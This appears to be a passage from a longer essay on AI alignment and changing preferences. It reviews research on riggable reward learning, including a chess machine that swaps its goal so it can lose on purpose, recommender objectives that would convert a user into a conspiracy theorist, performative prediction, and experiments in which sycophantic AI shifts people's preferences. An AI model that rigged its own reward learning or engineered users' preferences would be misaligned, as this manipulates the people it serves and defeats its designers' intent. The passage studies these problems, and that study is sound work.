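In a chess example, a coin toss decides whether a machine plays white or black, and its goal is supposed to be a win for its own side. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that its goal will be a win for its opponent. A white win and a black win each still have a probability of one half of becoming the goal, so the process is unriggable. But the machine will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

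Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, they can construct, for any unriggable process, an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function and so the same best behaviour. The constructed process can involve strange reward functions. In the career example, one is one and a half times the banker's reward function minus half the doctor's.

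A riggable learning process can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse by every reward function it might learn. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career the child adopts. Asking the mother then scores 9 by the banker's reward function and 0 by the doctor's, while asking the father scores 10 and 1. Asking the father is better by both, but the child still asks the mother, because her answer will make the child a banker, which scores 9, while the father's will make the child a doctor, which scores 1.

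In a simulation, a machine moved around a small grid where it could ask either parent about a career and then collect money or a stethoscope, which stood for the two careers. In one version, it had the information that both parents would say "doctor". It avoided them and went straight for the money, because it assigned equal probability to each career being right as long as it had not asked.

A person can also rig her deliberation, for example by consulting only the friend who will tell her what she hopes to hear. But the child who asks the mother cares only about scoring high on some reward function, no matter which one. Arneson attributed this attitude to satisfaction accounts, and someone already committed to medicine would not share it.

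### Asking what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any such process uninfluenceable. Designers might tell a machine to maximise the reward function that someone wrote and put in an envelope an hour ago. The machine cannot change it. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour's time, the machine can write the function itself. But the designers could instead refer to what someone would have written in an hour's time if the machine had never been turned on. The machine can still put its own function in the envelope, but doing so gives it no information about what the person would have written.

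More generally, the designers choose a default way of acting and define the right reward function as the one the machine would have learned by acting that way. In the simulation, the default was to walk straight to the mother, so the right career was whatever she would say. If the machine already knew she would say "banker", it went directly to the money and scored 9.9. A machine with the riggable process visited her first to record her answer, and scored 9.5.

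This removes the machine's influence but not the designers', since they choose the default. If they had made walking to the father the default, his answer would have counted as the right one. A woman deciding whether to marry could similarly ask what she would have wanted if nobody had proposed. But she would still need a reason to let that version of herself decide, just as she would need one to rely on her starting preferences.

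An uninfluenceable process does not prevent preference engineering either. A machine that followed Bykvist's diagonal rule would have a fixed reward function, so it would have nothing to rig, but it would still have a reason to give the woman in the inland flat the pill that changes her preferences.

Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Designers who want to prevent rigging must therefore make many decisions before the process starts, when they know least about their mistakes.

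### Reward functions that change with the person

In those examples the machine is uncertain which reward function is right. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers a machine that knows exactly what a person wants and how its actions will change what she wants. The paper extends the *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which each action earns a reward and affects the next state of the world. It adds the person's *cognitive state*, which includes her preferences and anything else that affects her evaluations, such as beliefs and moods. The machine's actions can change this state too.

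Each cognitive state has its own reward function, which scores every action, including actions the machine takes while she is in a different state. The model therefore resembles Bykvist's grid, with a row for each cognitive state. If no course of action scores best in every row, someone has to decide how to combine the rows.

In the main example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary state. His scores for each step are:

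| Bob's state | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his ordinary state and the system acts three times. The result depends on which Bob does the scoring:

- *Initial reward* uses his starting state throughout. Doing nothing scores 30 and showing him the theories scores −300, so the system leaves him alone.
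- *Final reward* uses the state he ends up in. Doing nothing scores 30, but showing him the theories scores 300, because the Bob who looks back is a conspiracy theorist.
- *Real-time reward* uses his state at each moment. Doing nothing scores 30. Showing him the theories scores −100 at first and then 100 twice, which makes 100, so the system converts him.

Initial reward gets this case right only because Bob does not start out as a conspiracy theorist. If he did, a system that maximised initial reward would keep him one, and would convert him again if he recovered.

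Initial reward can also go wrong when a person's starting preferences seem respectable. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but he would hate living as a poet. Judged by his initial preferences, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes. This resembles the marriage case, but here a machine holds Derek to his initial preference.

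Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all:

| Objective | How it judges | Converts ordinary Bob? | Pushes Derek? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's state at each moment | Yes | No |
| Final reward | By the state at the end | Yes | Yes, until the last step |
| Initial reward | By the state at the start | No | Yes |
| Natural shifts reward | By the states the person would have gone through without the machine | No | Yes |
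| Constrained real-time reward | By the state at each moment, but the machine may not alter how the person changes | No | No |
| Myopic reward | By the present state, looking one step ahead | No | Yes |
| Privileged reward | By one state that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every state must rate the result at least as high as inaction, and no permitted alternative may be better for one state without being worse for another | No | No |

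Only the constrained objective and ParetoUD (short for "unambiguous desirability") leave both men alone without the designers having to pick a favoured state. But in most of the examples, the machine does nothing under these objectives, which is a poor result for a tutor or a therapy chatbot. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either encourage unwanted influence or are too cautious.

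### The same numbers with a different story

Another of their examples shows why a better formula may not solve the problem. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she does not want the nudge. Once she has exercised, she is glad of it and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. Her scores for nudging are the same as Bob's for conspiracy theories.

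If the trainer should nudge Diana and the recommender should leave Bob alone, no rule based only on the scores and how they change can be right about both. Carroll and colleagues are not certain that nudging Diana is right, since she may have good reason to want some peace. But if it is at least permissible, the formula omits something that matters.

One possible way to distinguish Bob from Diana is by what each wants to want. Diana may wish to be someone who exercises, while Bob, before his conversion, presumably has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist. These are extended preferences, like those Voorhoeve attributes to Paul the artist. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot express them directly, because its reward functions do not score changes between cognitive states. Adding them would separate the two cases, but once converted, Bob might be as glad to have changed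 as Diana is.

Bob's case is also awkward for the diagonal rule, because real-time reward applies much the same idea at each moment. A defender of real-time reward could say that ordinary Bob has understated his objection. If he really hates the prospect of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should score it at −1,000 instead of −100, which would be enough to prevent it over three steps. Carroll and colleagues reply that the conspiracy-theorist Bob could then raise his own scores, and so on without end. Bykvist has a different defence. His grid includes only attitudes that are rational and the person's own, and Bob's attitudes after a recommender has converted him may be neither.

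ParetoUD compares every action with what would happen if the machine did nothing. It favours the status quo, as does a parliament of possible selves that needs unanimous agreement to change anything. Switching a machine off provides a baseline for this comparison, but a woman deciding whether to marry has no neutral option, since staying single will also shape what she wants.

### How far ahead the machine looks

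Having the machine look only a short way ahead may not prevent influence. With real-time reward, converting ordinary Bob scores less than doing nothing over two steps, since the scores of −100 and 100 cancel out while doing nothing scores 20. From three steps onwards, converting him scores more.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions, where the machine can change the person from one to the other but not back. If the average reward per step is higher after the change than it could be without it, maximising real-time reward over a long enough period always favours making the change. This result formalises the argument for preference engineering. The argument applies to a person judging her own life only if she scores each period by how she feels about it at the time and adds up the scores.

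A short horizon can also lead a system to influence its users. Clickbait gets more clicks today but makes readers distrust later recommendations, so a system that ignores later effects will keep recommending it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, according to a 2019 talk that Carroll and colleagues cite.

### When retraining settles

Many systems affect people without their operators intending it. The operators train a model on people's behaviour, put it to use, and train it again when the behaviour changes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that alter what they predict. For example, when a bank predicts that a borrower will default and charges a higher interest rate as a result, the higher rate makes default more likely.

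They ask when repeated retraining reaches a *stable point*, where the model is already the best fit to the behaviour it produces, so training it again changes nothing. Their condition involves three quantities:

- ε measures how far the data can shift when the model changes by a given amount.
- γ measures how sharply the model's error grows as it moves away from the best fit.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the error can change as the model or the data change.

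Retraining settles on a single stable point if ε is less than γ/β. Each round then multiplies the distance to that point by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1, much as the pianist's hours settled when k was 0.5. If ε is γ/β or more, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least a half and 1 if it is lower, so the retrained forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

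The condition guarantees nothing if any of its assumptions fails. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that the model reaches the exact stable point only in the limit, so in practice people stop retraining once the updates become small enough. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one reaches a stable point in a broader class of problems. Similarly, the pianist who alternated between 10 hours and none would settle on a steady number of hours if she responded to the average of her last two months.

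Even when retraining reaches a stable point, that point may not be the best one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and their formula can also describe a streaming service. Suppose that 70 per cent of a group of viewers would choose a comedy if the service made no prediction about them. Because the service promotes what it expects them to like, another 1 per cent of the group choose comedies for every 4 percentage points by which its prediction exceeds 50 per cent.

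The service first predicts that 70 per cent of viewers will choose comedies, and 75 per cent do. It retrains and predicts 75 per cent, and the share rises to 76.25 per cent. The prediction and the share eventually converge at about 76.7 per cent, where the average squared error is about 0.179. If the service instead predicted 90 per cent, 80 per cent would choose comedies. Its forecast would be wrong by 10 points, but the average squared error would fall to 0.17 because the viewers would have become more predictable.

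"Best" here means best for the forecaster. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, every stable point lies close to every optimum. Neither has to be good for the viewers. For a person judging her own life, a stable point corresponds to a self-endorsing option. She can use the mathematics to work out whether repeatedly acting on her latest preferences will lead her to such an option, but not whether she should be glad to reach it.

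### What experiments have found

These models assume that machines change what people want but do not measure how much. Most of the real examples that Carroll and colleagues could cite in 2024 were of systems exploiting people's reactions, such as clickbait and chatbots that flatter users. More recent experiments have measured people's preferences before and after they used an AI.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang et al., 2026) reports two experiments in which people recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, regardless of their choice, for a five-minute text chat. One experiment used GPT-4o and the other Claude Opus 4.6, and together they produced 944 usable results. After the chat, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to an AI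 said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person.

That gap is large for five minutes of conversation, but most of it came from people warming to human listeners, whom they found much less judgemental than they had expected. Among those assigned to a person, the share choosing an AI fell from about 62 per cent to 45.5. Judging from the group sizes, about 68 per cent of the people assigned to an AI had chosen one beforehand, so their preference hardly moved.

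Some of the change may also have come from learning. People who talked to an AI rated its emotional support more highly than they had predicted. If someone has always wanted the most supportive listener and learns that an AI is more supportive than she thought, her beliefs have changed but what she cares about has not, so her new choice need not involve a feedback loop.

A longer study by the same team, in collaboration with OpenAI, is better evidence of lasting change. The team randomly assigned 981 people to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Daily conversations shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a related effect from 12 sessions over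 three weeks with a sycophantic AI, one that flattered people or agreed with them too readily.

If an AI makes talking to people less satisfying, a woman may come to prefer the AI for that reason. Judged by her new preferences, she is right to choose it. But three or four weeks is short compared with a career or a marriage, and whom to confide in is only a small part of what anyone wants from life.

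Other preferences seem more stable. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people the descriptions they had written about 22 months earlier of how an AI should behave. Ninety-two per cent agreed that the descriptions still represented their preferences. People may be inclined to endorse their own words, and many could have changed without noticing. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that everything people want from AI is drifting.

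### Which changes should count

Carroll and colleagues avoid deciding which influence is legitimate by requiring that the result be acceptable from every cognitive state. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests limiting the amount of influence instead. Its rule of *bounded influence* caps the difference between how a person's preferences would develop with the system and how they would develop under some baseline policy. The cap applies at each step and to the total over a period, because many small changes could otherwise add up to a large one.

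In the emotional support experiments, the size of the AI's effect depends on the baseline. Talking to an AI made a difference of almost 25 percentage points compared with chatting with a human, but about 2 points compared with what the same people chose beforehand. A cap of 10 points would forbid the AI chat on the first comparison and allow it on the second.

A cap on preference change also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. A good teacher might exceed it by leading a student to love mathematics, while an app that made someone slightly more contemptuous of her friends might stay within it. The cap is therefore more useful as a safeguard against sudden mistakes than as a test of whether a change is good for the person.

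*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) looks at how changes in people's moral judgements come about. An AI should follow people's later answers if their judgements shifted because they worked out what they think, but treat the variation as noise if the answers vary at random. The same sequence of answers could come from either process, so a designer also has to know why the answers changed.

Researchers can ask people what kinds of influence they accept. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 per cent of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users, partly because they wanted to make their own decisions. Such objections give designers a reason to restrain a system before it has changed anyone's preferences. They are less useful to the people themselves, whose preferences also change through friends, work and marriage, and who cannot expect all of these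 influences to be neutral.
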